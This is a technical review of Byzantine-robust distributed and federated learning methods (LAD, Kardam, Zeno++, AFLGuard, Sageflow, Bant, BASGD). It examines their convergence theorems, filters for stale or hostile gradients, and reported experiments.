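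For large n, their theorem gives a floor of order ζ²√(κn(n − s)/(sb(n − b))). They compare this with κζ² and conclude that three blocks per worker are enough to lower the floor when 35 of 100 workers are Byzantine and κ = 1.5. But the theorem also requires 4κb(n − s)/(s(n − b)(n − 1)) to be below 1. With three blocks it is 1.06, so the theorem applies only with four or more. The basic argument for the error floor gives a lower value, κζ²(n − s)/(s(n − 1)), which is about a third of κζ² with three blocks.

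Li and colleagues tested LAD on linear regression with 100 workers, 20 of which multiplied their messages by −2. LAD reached a lower loss than the same robust rule without redundancy, and the advantage was larger when the blocks differed more. They also compared it with DRACO, an older coding method that removes the attackers' influence completely but requires 41 gradients per worker here. LAD came very close to DRACO with 20 gradients per worker. Both methods compute far more than ordinary robust training, which needs one gradient per worker, and the attack was not designed to keep the malicious messages within the spread of the honest ones.

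### Redundant data with compression

Unlike DRACO, LAD is compatible with compression. In Com-LAD, the compressed version, each worker averages its s gradients and then applies an unbiased compressor. Li and colleagues tested it with 30 Byzantine workers out of 100, three blocks per worker and 30 of 100 coordinates per message. With nearest neighbor mixing before the trimmed mean, Com-LAD reached the lowest loss of all methods tested. With the trimmed mean alone, it was slightly worse than the norm-based filter by Ghosh and colleagues. Li and colleagues call the extra computation negligible, although each worker computes three gradients instead of one, which triples the work.

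The theorem for Com-LAD does not cover this experiment. It requires roughly 4κωn/s to be below 1, and here it is above 200 even for the best possible κ. Even if every worker used all 100 blocks, the theorem would require messages to contain about three quarters of the coordinates.

The difficulty arises partly because Com-LAD workers choose their coordinates independently, so their messages would differ even if they all computed the same gradient. A shared mask would remove this variation, and the server could send one with almost no extra communication because it already sends every worker its assignment in each round.

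## Kardam and filtering stale gradients by how fast they change

The methods for local steps and compression all compare a set of reports, which an asynchronous server does not have. Otsuka and colleagues prove that the server cannot solve this by passing each gradient through a fixed function and averaging the results. If all honest workers send v, a robust rule must return v whatever the Byzantine workers send, so the function must give the same output for every hostile vector. The function is therefore constant, and its output cannot depend on what the honest workers send either.

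Waiting for a few gradients and comparing those doesn't solve the problem either. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) points out that successive gradients may all come from the same Byzantine worker. Honest gradients also differ because of staleness. Suppose the loss is x², so the gradient is 2x. A worker that received the model x = 1 reports 2, and a worker that received x = 0.6 reports 1.2, although both have the same data and make no errors.

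A server that knew the smoothness constant L, which is 2 here, could allow for this, because gradients at models 0.4 apart can differ by at most 0.8. But L is usually unknown, and the curvature of the loss varies with the model's parameters. Measuring the curvature directly requires a matrix of second derivatives, which has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters.

*Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) introduced Kardam, the first method for asynchronous training with Byzantine workers. Kardam combines a filter on how fast gradients change, a limit on how often each worker can contribute, and smaller weights for stale gradients. It estimates the curvature from gradients that the workers have computed anyway. It assumes that honest workers draw from the same data and that fewer than a third of all workers are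 Byzantine.

### The filter on the rate of change

Each worker divides the change between its last two gradients by the distance between the two models on which it computed them:

worker's rate = ‖g − g_previous‖ / ‖x − x_previous‖.

In the example, a worker that reports 2 at x = 1 and then 1.2 at x = 0.6 has a rate of 0.8/0.4 = 2, which equals L. When a gradient g arrives, the server computes a similar rate for it. It compares g with the gradient h that it applied last, and divides by the length of the last update:

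server's rate = ‖g − h‖ / ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖.

The server accepts g only if this rate is no higher than the (n − b)th smallest of the workers' rates. With ten workers and b = 3, that is the seventh smallest.

Suppose the last update moved the model from 0.62 to 0.60, and the gradient used for that update was 1.24. An honest worker at 0.60 reports 1.20. The server divides the change in the gradient by the change in the model, gets 0.04/0.02 = 2, and accepts the gradient. A Byzantine worker that reverses the gradient and multiplies it by ten sends −12, which gives a rate of 662.

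Byzantine workers can lie about their own rates, but the threshold stays within the range of honest rates. If three of ten workers claim enormous rates, the threshold, which is the seventh-smallest rate, is the highest honest one. If the three claim rates near zero, the threshold is the fourth-lowest honest rate. The server computes the rate of the gradient a worker is sending, so the worker cannot misreport it.

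The filter also rejects some honest workers only because they are ahead of or behind the others. Damaskinos and colleagues mention fast workers that reach a strongly curved region first, and slow workers that report from a curved region the others have left.

### Why the server must limit repeated reports

Damaskinos and colleagues prove that a single Byzantine worker defeats any asynchronous method if there is no limit on how long honest reports can be delayed or on how many gradients in a row the server accepts from one worker. The Byzantine worker can send many gradients before any honest one arrives and, if the server accepts them all, steer the model in any direction. Since honest delays have no limit, it can keep doing so indefinitely.

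The proof assumes that the server cannot recognise the harmful gradients. This is reasonable if the server has no information beyond what workers send, because the Byzantine worker could send correct gradients of a different loss, exactly as an honest worker would if that loss were the true one. A server with trusted data of its own can distinguish the two cases, which is why Zeno++ does not need to limit repeated reports.

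Damaskinos and colleagues sketch a second proof. If a method tolerated Byzantine workers without such a limit, machines could use it to agree on a value despite unlimited delays. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that this is impossible if even one machine may fail.

Kardam uses a frequency filter to limit how many recently accepted gradients can come from any b workers. The server keeps a list of the workers that sent the last 2b accepted gradients. When a new gradient passes the rate filter, the server adds its sender to the list and checks the 2b + 1 entries. It rejects the gradient if any group of b workers accounts for more than b entries. The Byzantine workers are one such group, so at least b + 1 of any 2b + 1 consecutive accepted gradients come from honest workers.

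The rule requires all 2b + 1 gradients to come from different workers, because if one worker appeared twice, that worker and any b − 1 others on the list would account for at least b + 1 entries. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the filter may be too harsh and can make workers take turns in a shuffled order.

Taking turns can remove the speed advantage of asynchronous training. In the earlier example, two workers need one second per gradient and a third needs ten. Suppose there is also a Byzantine worker that sends nothing. With b = 1, any three consecutive accepted gradients must come from three different workers, so the honest workers have to rotate. In ten seconds the server accepts 3 of their 21 gradients, as many as in synchronous training. In general, if the Byzantine workers send nothing, the server can proceed without waiting for the slowest n − 3b − 1 honest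 workers. That is 69 workers for n = 100 and b = 10, but none for n = 10 and b = 3.

### Weights for stale gradients

Kardam multiplies each accepted gradient by a weight that is 1 for a fresh gradient and falls as the staleness τ grows. An earlier method, DynSGD, used the weight 1/(1 + τ). Damaskinos and colleagues allow any strictly decreasing function and recommend an exponential one such as e^(−0.2τ).

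Kardam's convergence theorem does not support giving stale gradients less weight when the server applies gradients one at a time. The theorem sets the step size inversely proportional to the average weight of the gradients in an update. With a single gradient, the step size cancels the effect of the weight, so a stale gradient moves the model as far as a fresh one would. Under this step size, the weights make a difference only if the server collects several gradients per update, which Kardam permits.

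### How many honest updates pass

The rate filter always treats some honest gradients as suspicious. Damaskinos and colleagues define the slowdown as the share of all delivered updates that come from honest workers and pass the filter, and they give the bounds

(n − 2b)/(n − b) ≤ slowdown ≤ (n − b)/n.

For n = 10 and b = 3, these are 4/7 and 7/10. If every worker is honest, the filter accepts the seven workers with the lowest rates. If three are Byzantine, they can claim tiny rates and send gradients that hardly change. The threshold then falls to the fourth-lowest honest rate, and only four of the seven honest workers pass. So 4/7 is a share of honest updates. The paper defines the slowdown as a share of all updates, which would make it 4/10.

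The proof counts the workers whose own rates are below the threshold, but the filter tests the server's rate, which has a different denominator. Nothing in the proof connects the two rates.

### The constant terms in the convergence theorem

In this report's notation, the theorem bounds the average squared gradient norm by terms that shrink like 1/√T plus

σ² + 2LDσ + L²D² = (σ + LD)²,

where D limits how far the model can be from the origin. This error floor is so high that the theorem guarantees almost nothing. According to the supplement to *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, it comes from products between different gradients in the same update, and the proof appears to use LD as a limit on the length of the true gradient. If that limit holds, the squared gradient norm is at most L²D² at every model training can reach, even if training makes no progress. With LD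 = 10 and σ = 4, the theorem allows 196, while the limit alone gives 100.

Another theorem shows that accepted gradients point, on average, within a certain angle of the true gradient if the true gradient is longer than σ. This condition fails near a stationary point, as does the similar condition in Blanchard and colleagues' result for Krum.

The proof starts from the last honest gradient, which the server accepted at most b updates earlier. Each later gradient can differ from the one before it by at most the filter's threshold times the length of an update. The proof then replaces the threshold with L and concludes that these differences vanish, because updates get shorter during training. But when gradients are noisy, the threshold can be far above L, because two gradients from nearly the same model still differ by their noise. Shorter updates then raise the workers' measured rates of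 change, and with them the threshold, so the threshold times the length of an update need not shrink.

### Tests on CIFAR-100

Damaskinos and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using ten workers and b = 3. Their theorem on angles requires more than 3b + 1 workers, so ten is one too few. Most runs had no attackers and tested the staleness weights. With an average staleness of 12 updates, training without these weights diverged. The weight e^(−0.5τ), which is only 0.0025 at τ = 12, slowed training by shrinking many gradients to almost nothing. The weight e^(−0.2τ) gave faster training than 1/(1 + τ).

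The order reversed with longer delays. At a staleness of 40, e^(−0.2τ) is 0.0003 and 1/(1 + τ) is 0.024, so the exponential weight discards gradients that the inverse weight still uses. The best weight therefore depends on how stale the gradients usually are.

Without attackers, Kardam dropped 27.9% of gradients with the weight 1/(1 + τ) and 19.6% with the exponential weight, according to the conference poster by Damaskinos and colleagues. They report no loss of progress per update. They also say the drop rates agree with their bounds, but the upper bound implies that the filter drops at least 30%. Dropping fewer gradients is good for training, but it confirms that the proof doesn't describe the filter exactly.

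In the one test with attackers, three of the ten workers sent −10g instead of their gradient g, and Kardam rejected all of these messages. The paper does not report how many honest gradients passed during the attack. Because Kardam rejected every Byzantine gradient, its frequency filter would have made the seven honest workers take turns in a fixed order, at the speed of the slowest.

### Two replications

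Xie and colleagues ran the same attack when they compared Kardam with Zeno++. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, of which four or eight were Byzantine, and added random delays. Kardam again rejected every Byzantine gradient, but it also rejected nearly 99% of the honest ones. Training was extremely slow and made no progress when delays were long. Kardam did worse than training without workers on the server's own 2,500 validation images.

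This test fell outside Kardam's guarantees. Damaskinos and colleagues assume that fewer than a third of the workers are Byzantine, and four out of ten exceeds that limit. One reason Xie and colleagues give for the poor result is that their setup did not guarantee an important assumption, that at least b + 1 of any 2b + 1 successive gradients the server receives come from honest workers. Damaskinos and colleagues, however, say the frequency filter enforces this property among the gradients it accepts.

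The frequency filter alone could cause most of the rejections in such a test. With b = 4, it requires any nine consecutive updates to come from different workers. Only six workers are honest, so if the rate filter rejects every Byzantine gradient, the server stops permanently after at most six updates. Some runs still made slow progress, which suggests this is not exactly what happened. Xie and colleagues may have used a lower b, as in their runs without attackers, where b was 2.

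Yang and Li (2023) tested Kardam under conditions closer to its own assumptions in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*. They trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 with 30 workers, three of which sent −10g. Their published counts work out to 11,390 gradients per worker, honest or Byzantine, so the attackers did not flood the server. The table shows how many gradients Kardam rejected for three settings of b.

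| Setting of b | Honest, by frequency filter | Honest, by rate filter | Honest, total | Byzantine, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.2% | 41.0% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| 8 | 28.3% | 28.3% | 56.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 | 85.1% | 3.9% | 89.1% | 89.1% |

Kardam rejected honest and Byzantine gradients at the same rate, so it did no better than rejecting gradients at random. Training did not converge with any of these settings. The frequency filter's share grew with b, as its rule would suggest, because the rule requires 7 different workers in a row for b = 3 and 29 out of 30 for b = 14. Without attackers, Kardam took about 30% longer than plain asynchronous training to complete 160 passes over the data.

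In both replications, Kardam rejected far too many honest gradients under this attack, but the results for Byzantine gradients differed. Kardam rejected all of them in Xie and colleagues' experiments, but only about half in Yang and Li's when its setting matched the number of attackers. The model in Yang and Li's runs may have diverged early, which would have made honest gradients as meaningless as Byzantine ones. Differences between implementations could also matter, and both teams were presenting methods that compete with Kardam.

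Xie and colleagues note that Kardam also depends on knowing which worker sent each gradient. A Byzantine worker that can pose as several others could get past the frequency filter and supply several of the rates that set the threshold.

### Why the filter may reject honest gradients

One possible cause, inferred from the definitions of the two rates, is that they divide by different distances. The server divides by the length of a single update, whereas a worker divides by the distance between its successive models, which usually covers many updates. Without noise this need not matter, since the gradient changes more over a longer distance. But noise is equally large over any distance, so dividing by a shorter one inflates the rate.

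In the example with loss x², suppose every honest gradient is off by 0.2 in either direction. A worker's gradients at x = 1 and x = 0.6 then differ by 0.4 to 1.2, and dividing by the distance of 0.4 gives a rate between 1 and 3. When the server compares gradients at x = 0.62 and x = 0.60, their errors have opposite signs half the time. The gradients then differ by 0.36 or 0.44, dividing by 0.02 gives a rate of 18 or 22, and the server rejects an honest gradient.

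With many parameters, the errors of two gradients almost never match by chance, so the server could reject nearly everything. When noise is much larger than the true gradient, two honest gradients differ by about √2σ. If we ignore the staleness weight, an update has length γσ, so the server's rate is about √2/γ. If m updates separate a worker's successive models, their random directions partly cancel and the models are about γσ√m apart. The worker's rate is therefore √m times lower than the server's, or about 3 times lower when ten workers take turns and the server accepts everything.

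This fits the result of Xie and colleagues, in which Kardam caught every −10g message but also rejected most honest gradients. It also fits the harm from long delays. A new gradient and the last applied one may come from models many updates apart, but the server still divides their difference by the length of one update, which inflates the new gradient's measured rate of change even without noise.

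Other results fit this explanation less well. The CIFAR-100 runs without attackers should have shown the same effect, but Kardam dropped fewer than 30% of gradients there. Either noise mattered less in those runs, or the code compared rates differently from the paper's description. The effect should also weaken as rejections increase. If the server rejects 90% of gradients from ten workers, only about one update separates a worker's successive models, so both rates have similar denominators.

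Something else must therefore explain a rejection rate of 99%. The server keeps comparing new gradients with the last accepted one, so an accepted gradient with an unusually large error can block honest reports for a long time. This may be the cause, or the frequency filter may be. Recording both rates in a run without attackers would show how much the difference between them matters.

If the explanation is right, the filter rejects honest workers more readily than a careful attacker. A Byzantine worker that knows the last applied gradient can send a copy with a small shift added. The copy contains no fresh noise, so only the shift counts towards the server's rate. In the noisy case above, with m = 10, a shift of about 0.45σ can still pass, while two honest gradients typically differ by 1.4σ. Three Byzantine workers reporting in a row can each shift the previous one's gradient further in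 the same direction, for a total of about 1.3σ.

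## Zeno++ and checking each update against trusted data

A server running Kardam compares each gradient with earlier messages from workers, so Byzantine workers can influence the comparison. With Zeno++, the server compares each gradient with one it computes itself on a small trusted dataset.

The idea comes from Zeno, an earlier synchronous method by Xie and colleagues that ranks gradients by how much they would lower the loss on trusted data. Zeno works as long as at least one worker is honest. An asynchronous server receives updates one at a time and can't rank them against each other, so Zeno++ uses a fixed threshold instead.

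### The test for one gradient

Let fₛ be the loss on a random batch of the trusted data, and let v be its gradient. When a worker's gradient arrives, the server takes these steps:

1. It rescales the gradient to the length of v and calls the result g.
2. It computes the inner product ⟨v, g⟩, which is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors.
3. It accepts g if γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε, and then sets x ← x − γg. Otherwise it discards g and leaves the model unchanged.
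4. After every k updates, or whenever it is idle, it draws a new trusted batch and recomputes v in the background.

The term γ⟨v, g⟩ estimates how much the step would lower the loss on the trusted data. The constant ρ sets the minimum progress required, and ε allows for a small setback. A prototype called Zeno+ measured the trusted loss before and after each proposed step, which was too slow in practice. Zeno++ computes only one inner product per message and can reuse v for many messages.

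Suppose v = (1, 0), γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1. A worker sends (3, 4), which the server rescales to (0.6, 0.8). The left side of the test is 0.06 − 0.002 = 0.058, above the threshold of −0.01, so the gradient passes. If a Byzantine worker sends (−30, 40), the server rescales it to (−0.6, 0.8). The left side is then −0.06 − 0.002 = −0.062, so the server rejects the gradient.

The test uses neither the sender's identity nor the gradient's age. Workers can therefore be anonymous, and a gradient that is a thousand updates old passes if it still points downhill at the current model, though v has to be reasonably recent. The impossibility theorem for unlimited delays does not apply to a server with trusted data. Because the server checks every message separately, a Byzantine majority cannot outvote the honest workers.

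### What passes at the published settings

After rescaling, g and v have the same length, so the test reduces to a condition on the cosine between them:

cosine ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖².

In their experiments, Xie and colleagues used the values from the example above (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1), which make the limit 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖².

| ‖v‖² | Lowest cosine that passes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0 |
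| 1 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | −0.48 |
| 0.098 or less | −1 (every direction) |

The test therefore weakens as the trusted gradient v shrinks. Once ‖v‖² is below about 0.098, even the exact reverse of v passes. Rescaling limits the damage by making a reversed step at most as long as an honest one. If reversed steps raise the loss, v grows again and the server starts to reject them. Byzantine workers can keep the model from settling, but they can't move it far with reversed gradients alone.

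Steps that point only slightly uphill pass for longer. If v is up to date, an accepted step can raise the trusted loss by up to about γε − ρ‖v‖², which is 0.008 when ‖v‖ = 1. An honest gradient with a cosine of 0.3 lowers it by 0.03, so the uphill steps do little harm if all workers report equally often. But in the earlier flooding example, where a Byzantine worker sends 100 updates while the honest workers send 21, it could raise the loss by 0.8 while they lower it by 0.63. Setting ε to zero would prevent this and might otherwise make little difference, since Xie and colleagues found that Zeno++ was generally insensitive to ε.

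### The convergence theorem

The theorem for nonconvex losses assumes that the training loss f and the trusted loss fₛ are L-smooth and that their squared gradient norms never exceed V₁. It also assumes that ‖∇fₛ‖² never falls below some V₂ > 0, and that ∇fₛ differs from ∇f by at most V₃ in mean square. In the 2019 preprint, Xie and colleagues require γ < min(1, 1/L) and ρ ≥ α√γV₁/V₂ for some constant α > 0. The average squared gradient norm over T updates is then at most

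Δ₀/(α√γT) + (√γ/α) × O(k²V₁ + V₃ + ε).

For γ = 1/(LT), they simplify this to a rate of 1/(α√T).

The bound does not include the number of Byzantine workers or the staleness of their gradients. However, T counts only accepted updates, and the theorem does not guarantee that honest gradients will be accepted, so it does not bound how long training takes.

The lower limit on ρ causes a more serious problem. Since g and v have the same length, ⟨v, g⟩ is at most ‖v‖². The server can therefore accept a gradient only if ρ ≤ γ(1 + ε/‖v‖²), and this is at most γ(1 + ε/V₂). Combining this with the theorem's lower limit on ρ gives

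√γ/α ≥ V₁/(V₂ + ε).

The proof's error term includes (√γ/α)(V₁/2 + ε), which is then at least V₁/2, and at least V₁ if V₁ ≥ 2V₂. But the theorem already assumes that the squared gradient norm is at most V₁, so the bound adds almost nothing. With the experimental values of γ and ρ, the bound is at least 25V₁. Longer training doesn't help, because with γ = 1/(LT) the constant α must shrink like 1/√T, which cancels the stated rate.

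A simpler argument shows what the test does guarantee. Suppose v is always the exact gradient of the loss on all the trusted data at the current model. By smoothness, each accepted step lowers that loss by at least

(ρ − Lγ²/2)‖v‖² − γε.

If ρ > Lγ²/2, adding up these decreases shows that the average of ‖v‖² eventually falls to at most γε/(ρ − Lγ²/2), or zero for ε = 0. Accepted updates therefore lead to a stationary point of the trusted loss, whoever sends them. How well the resulting model fits the workers' data depends on how well the trusted data represent them.

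### Half of the honest gradients rejected

Xie and colleagues compared Zeno++ with Kardam on CIFAR-10, taking the server's trusted images at random from the training set and dividing the rest among the workers. With four of the ten workers Byzantine, Zeno++ learned slightly more slowly than plain asynchronous training did without an attack. With eight Byzantine workers, Zeno++ was slower but still made reasonable progress, while plain asynchronous training failed.

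Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest gradients. At these settings, the server rejects a gradient only if its cosine with v is below 0.02, so these honest gradients were nearly perpendicular to v or pointed against it, even though the workers and the server had similar data. The likely causes are noise and delays in both the workers' gradients and v.

Training only on the server's 2,500 images gave poor results on both training and test data. Zeno++ did much better, so the accepted gradients added information that the trusted data lacked.

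The server used a batch of 128 images for every ten updates, only a tenth of what the workers computed for those updates. But with 1,000 workers, the server would have to compute as fast as 100 of them to refresh v every ten updates. Xie and colleagues suggest refreshing v once per n updates instead, but then v could be up to 1,000 updates old.

### AFLGuard and a limit on distance

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, replace the test on direction with one on distance. The server accepts a gradient g, without rescaling it, if

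‖g − v‖ ≤ λ‖v‖.

If λ is below 1, every accepted gradient has a positive component along v. If λ is above 1, some reversed gradients are also accepted. Fang and colleagues used λ = 1.5 or 1.8, at which a Byzantine worker can get −0.5v or −0.8v accepted, respectively.

Noise makes a small λ impractical. As in the analysis of Kardam, two honest gradients that consist mostly of noise differ by about 1.4 times their length, so a server with λ = 1 would reject such a gradient. In tests on handwritten digits, λ = 0.5 gave a high error rate because the server rejected too many honest updates, while λ = 5 let two of the attacks succeed.

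Their theorem covers any number of Byzantine workers, for strongly convex losses and trusted data from the same distribution as the workers' data. It shows that the distance to the best model shrinks by a factor of 1 − q per update, down to an error that is smaller for larger trusted datasets. But q is less than γL(1 − λ), so it is negative for λ = 1.5 and the bound grows with every update. The theorem therefore covers none of the main experiments, including the one on synthetic data that Fang and colleagues designed to satisfy its assumptions.

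Reversed gradients of limited length do little harm when attackers are a minority and send updates no more often than other workers. If 45% of updates are −0.5v and the rest average v, the mean update is still 0.325v. But if the Byzantine worker in the flooding example sent −0.5v 100 times, those updates would outweigh 21 honest updates of v.

In the experiments, 20% of the workers were Byzantine and the server had 100 trusted examples. On CIFAR-10, AFLGuard had an error rate of 26% without an attack, the same as plain asynchronous training, while Zeno++ had 41%. Under an attack tailored to AFLGuard, the error rates were 36% for AFLGuard and 82% for Zeno++. (This version of Zeno++ accepted only gradients with a positive cosine, which is stricter than the original whenever ‖v‖² is below 5.)

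Fang and colleagues also varied how well the trusted data represented the workers' data. On handwritten digits, they increased the share of trusted images that showed one particular digit. The table gives test error rates.

| Share of one digit | Zeno++, no attack | AFLGuard, no attack | Zeno++, tailored attack | AFLGuard, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 5% | 7% | 6% |
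| 50% | 8% | 6% | 10% | 7% |
| 80% | 55% | 6% | 88% | 10% |
| 100% | 88% | 11% | 90% | 12% |

Surprisingly, AFLGuard still works when every trusted image shows the same digit, probably because its limit is loose. With λ = 1.5, a gradient perpendicular to v passes if it is at most 1.12 times as long as v, so the test works largely as a limit on length. This is enough to stop −10g or large random vectors, but that is little evidence that it protects against shorter hostile gradients. The server's knowledge was also less skewed than it appears in the table, because Fang and colleagues chose λ with 200 further images drawn evenly from all ten digits.

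### Sageflow and checks on whole models

Cosines and distances are less informative when workers take many local steps on unusual data. In *Sageflow* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2021), the server tests the workers' models on public data. Sageflow is partly synchronous. At fixed intervals, the server groups the models that have arrived by the version they started from. It filters and averages each group, then combines the averages, giving less weight to staler groups.

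Within each group, the server drops models whose average entropy is above a threshold. Entropy is high when a model spreads its predictions evenly over all classes. The server also gives less weight to models with a higher loss on the public data.

Loss and entropy catch different attacks. In one attack, Byzantine workers send −0.1 times their model, which makes its predictions nearly random. With ten classes, random guessing gives a loss of about 2.3. Loss may not reveal this attack, because an honest worker with images of only two classes may be confidently wrong about the other eight and have a higher loss. Entropy separates the two models because the honest worker's is confident and the attacker's is not. When attackers train on false labels, their models are also confident, but their loss is high.

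Park and colleagues tested Sageflow on CIFAR-10 with 100 workers that each held data from two classes. Some reports arrived late, and 20% of the workers in each round were Byzantine. Sageflow reached 63.8% accuracy when attackers sent −0.1 times their model and 64.9% when they used false labels. Taking the geometric median within each group instead gave 10.0% and 64.2%, respectively. An adaptation of Zeno+, which rejected models whose loss was too far above that of the shared model, stayed at or below the 10% expected from guessing. This setting was hard for Zeno+ because each worker trained its model for five local passes over only two classes.

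Sageflow's convergence bound for strongly convex losses includes the excess loss of the Byzantine models that pass the filter, multiplied by their weights. Park and colleagues do not bound this quantity in terms of the attack or the public data. The theorem therefore shows that training works if the filter works, and the evidence that the filter works is experimental.

Checking models also takes much more computation than computing an inner product. With 20 reports per round and 1,000 public images, the server performs 20,000 image evaluations each round.

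### Bant and the floor without an honest majority

*Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) returns to synchronous training and turns Zeno's score into a weight. In its method, Bant, the server measures how much each gradient alone would lower the loss on the trusted data. A worker's new weight is a mixture of its old weight and its share of the total decrease. If three gradients change the loss by −0.03, −0.01 and +0.5, their shares are 75%, 25% and zero. The old weight protects an honest worker with one unlucky batch, but also a Byzantine worker that used to behave well. The server therefore leaves out any gradient that raises the trusted loss in the current round, whatever the worker's weight.

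The theorem for Bant requires a convex trusted loss. A second method, Autobant, drops this requirement by choosing the weights that minimise the trusted loss after the step. With step size γ ≤ 1/(13L), its average squared gradient norm after T rounds is at most

4Δ₀/(γT) + 6Lγσ²/(n − b) + 3ζ² + 2E + 4s/γ.

Here ζ² bounds how far each honest worker's gradient differs from ∇f, apart from a small part that may grow with ‖∇f‖². E is the error from having a limited number of trusted examples, and s is the error in finding the best weights. The guarantee requires only one honest worker.

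The heterogeneity term 3ζ² does not depend on how many workers are Byzantine. The basic argument for robust aggregation gives κζ² instead, where κ can be close to zero when few workers are Byzantine. The lower limit on κ exceeds 3 only when more than 43% of the workers are Byzantine. Judging by these bounds, the error floor with trusted data is lower than with robust aggregation when many workers are Byzantine, but can be higher when few are.

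This error can arise without any attacker. Suppose half the workers have the loss ½(x − 1)² and the other half ½(x + 1)², so the average loss is lowest at 0. The server's data match the first group, and it accepts only gradients with the same sign as v. Between −1 and 1, the second group's gradients always have the opposite sign, so the server rejects them all and training settles at 1. The gradient of the average loss there is 1, and its square equals ζ².

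Finding Autobant's weights can also take a lot of computation. Molodtsov and colleagues call this computation uncritical, at about (log n)/s² steps per round. But the bound contains the term 4s/γ, so with γ = 0.01, keeping this term to at most 0.1 requires s ≤ 0.00025, which makes 1/s² at least 16 million. In practice they used far less exact solutions, and Autobant did somewhat worse than Bant under several attacks.

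The proof for the original Zeno contains an error. It treats the trusted batch as an unbiased measure of the new model's loss, but the server has just used that batch to choose the update, so the model will tend to look better on it than it really is. The proof for Zeno++ avoids this by bounding the difference between the trusted and true gradients directly.

The most realistic test was to detect an irregular heartbeat in heart recordings from five hospitals, with 100 recordings from a separate public collection as trusted data. Bant's F1 score, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.83 without an attack and 0.68 when four of the five hospitals sent the honest average with its sign reversed and its size halved. As expected, robust rules that need an honest majority scored below 0.13 under that attack. With two hostile hospitals,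 whose messages imitated ordinary variation, Bant scored 0.77 and the best robust rule 0.59. Trusted data can therefore also help when most workers are honest, despite the larger heterogeneity term in the bound.

### Where the trusted data come from

*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) calls a dataset on the server problematic for privacy, because federated learning is meant to keep data with their owners. Molodtsov and colleagues object in particular to methods that need a representative sample from every device.

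The proposed sources avoid this to different degrees. Xie and colleagues suggest a trusted third party, or trusted workers who upload some of their data with added noise. Fang and colleagues give the example of a phone keyboard that predicts the next word, for which Google could collect text from its employees. Park and colleagues point to public medical data, as in the test with heart recordings.

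Even when the trusted data are public, Sageflow's server must examine each worker's model separately, so it cannot protect workers' privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of their reports. Zeno++, AFLGuard and Bant have the same limitation in their basic forms.

Data that are easy to collect may also differ from the workers' data. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *SecureAFL* that a close match is often unrealistic, although one of them, Minghong Fang, had earlier argued in the AFLGuard paper that the trusted data could differ considerably from the workers' data. SecureAFL avoids trusted data by comparing each worker's new update with its previous one, which requires the server to know who sent each update. Trusted data must also be kept clean, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that AFLGuard may fail if an attacker poisons its trusted data.

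Even clean and representative data test a model only on the inputs they contain, and ordinary trusted examples do not include the inputs that trigger a backdoor. Attackers who scale up their reports to install the backdoor quickly are easy to catch, and in Park and colleagues' tests with no late reports, Sageflow kept the success rate of such backdoors below 3%. When the attackers did not scale up their reports, Sageflow only slowed the backdoor down.

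## BASGD and comparing workers without waiting for all of them

Without trusted data, an asynchronous server has to compare workers with one another, so it needs several reports at once. It can hold reports until it has enough, or keep every worker's latest report and reuse it.

BASGD, short for buffered asynchronous stochastic gradient descent, holds reports back. Yang and Li (2021), in *BASGD*, introduced the method, and their 2023 paper extended it with momentum. The server keeps B buffers, at most one per worker, and assigns each worker to a buffer. When a gradient arrives, the server takes these steps:

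1. It adds the gradient to the sender's buffer, which stores the average of all gradients received since the last update.
2. If every buffer now holds at least one gradient, it applies a robust rule to the B averages, moves the model and empties the buffers.
3. Whether or not the model has moved, it sends the current model back to the worker, which starts again at once.

The workers never wait, but the model does.

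### Fifteen workers and five buffers

Yang and Li illustrate the method with 15 workers, numbered 0 to 14, and five buffers. A worker's buffer number is the remainder when the worker's number is divided by 5, so workers 0, 5 and 10 share buffer 0.

Suppose workers 2 and 9 are Byzantine. They can set the averages of buffers 2 and 4 to any value. Buffers 0, 1 and 3 still hold only honest gradients, so the median of the five averages lies between honest values on every coordinate. If the Byzantine workers were 5 and 10 instead, they would corrupt only buffer 0. A Byzantine worker that sends 100 gradients can still corrupt only the buffer it is assigned to.

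Three Byzantine workers control the median if they are in three different buffers, which happens 59% of the time when the three are chosen at random. With one buffer per worker, the median would tolerate seven Byzantine workers.

Sharing buffers also wastes honest work. Workers 2 and 9 share their buffers with four honest workers, and the attackers can cancel those workers' gradients. The assignment of workers to buffers stays fixed unless training stalls, so if those four workers hold unusual data, the model may never learn from it.

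### How many buffers to use

The robust rule needs a majority of honest buffers, so B must be at least 2b + 1. Yang and Li advise setting B according to the largest share of Byzantine workers that the system should tolerate. More buffers mean fewer updates, because the server has to fill all of them before each update.

Adding buffers reduces the lower bound on κ, which is b/(B − 2b) when buffers take the place of workers. For two Byzantine workers, the bound is 2 with five buffers and about 0.18 with fifteen. With five buffers, each honest buffer averages about three gradients, which cuts the noise variance to σ²/3, but the product of the bound and the variance is still 0.67σ², compared with 0.18σ² for fifteen buffers.

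With fifteen buffers, however, every update waits for the slowest worker. With five, each buffer needs a gradient from only one of its three workers. Training still stalls if all three workers for any buffer are slow or offline, so the server keeps a timer. If no update happens within a set time, the server empties all buffers, spreads the workers that have recently responded evenly over them and restarts the timer. It doesn't need to notify the workers of the change.

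Reassignment helps only if at least B workers respond. With 15 workers and 15 buffers, a single Byzantine worker that sends nothing leaves one buffer empty and stops training permanently. To tolerate b silent workers as well as b hostile ones, B must be between 2b + 1 and n − b. With 15 workers, 9 to 11 buffers satisfy this for b = 4, but no number does for b = 5. If attackers can also stay silent, BASGD therefore needs fewer than a third of the workers to be Byzantine, the same limit as Kardam.

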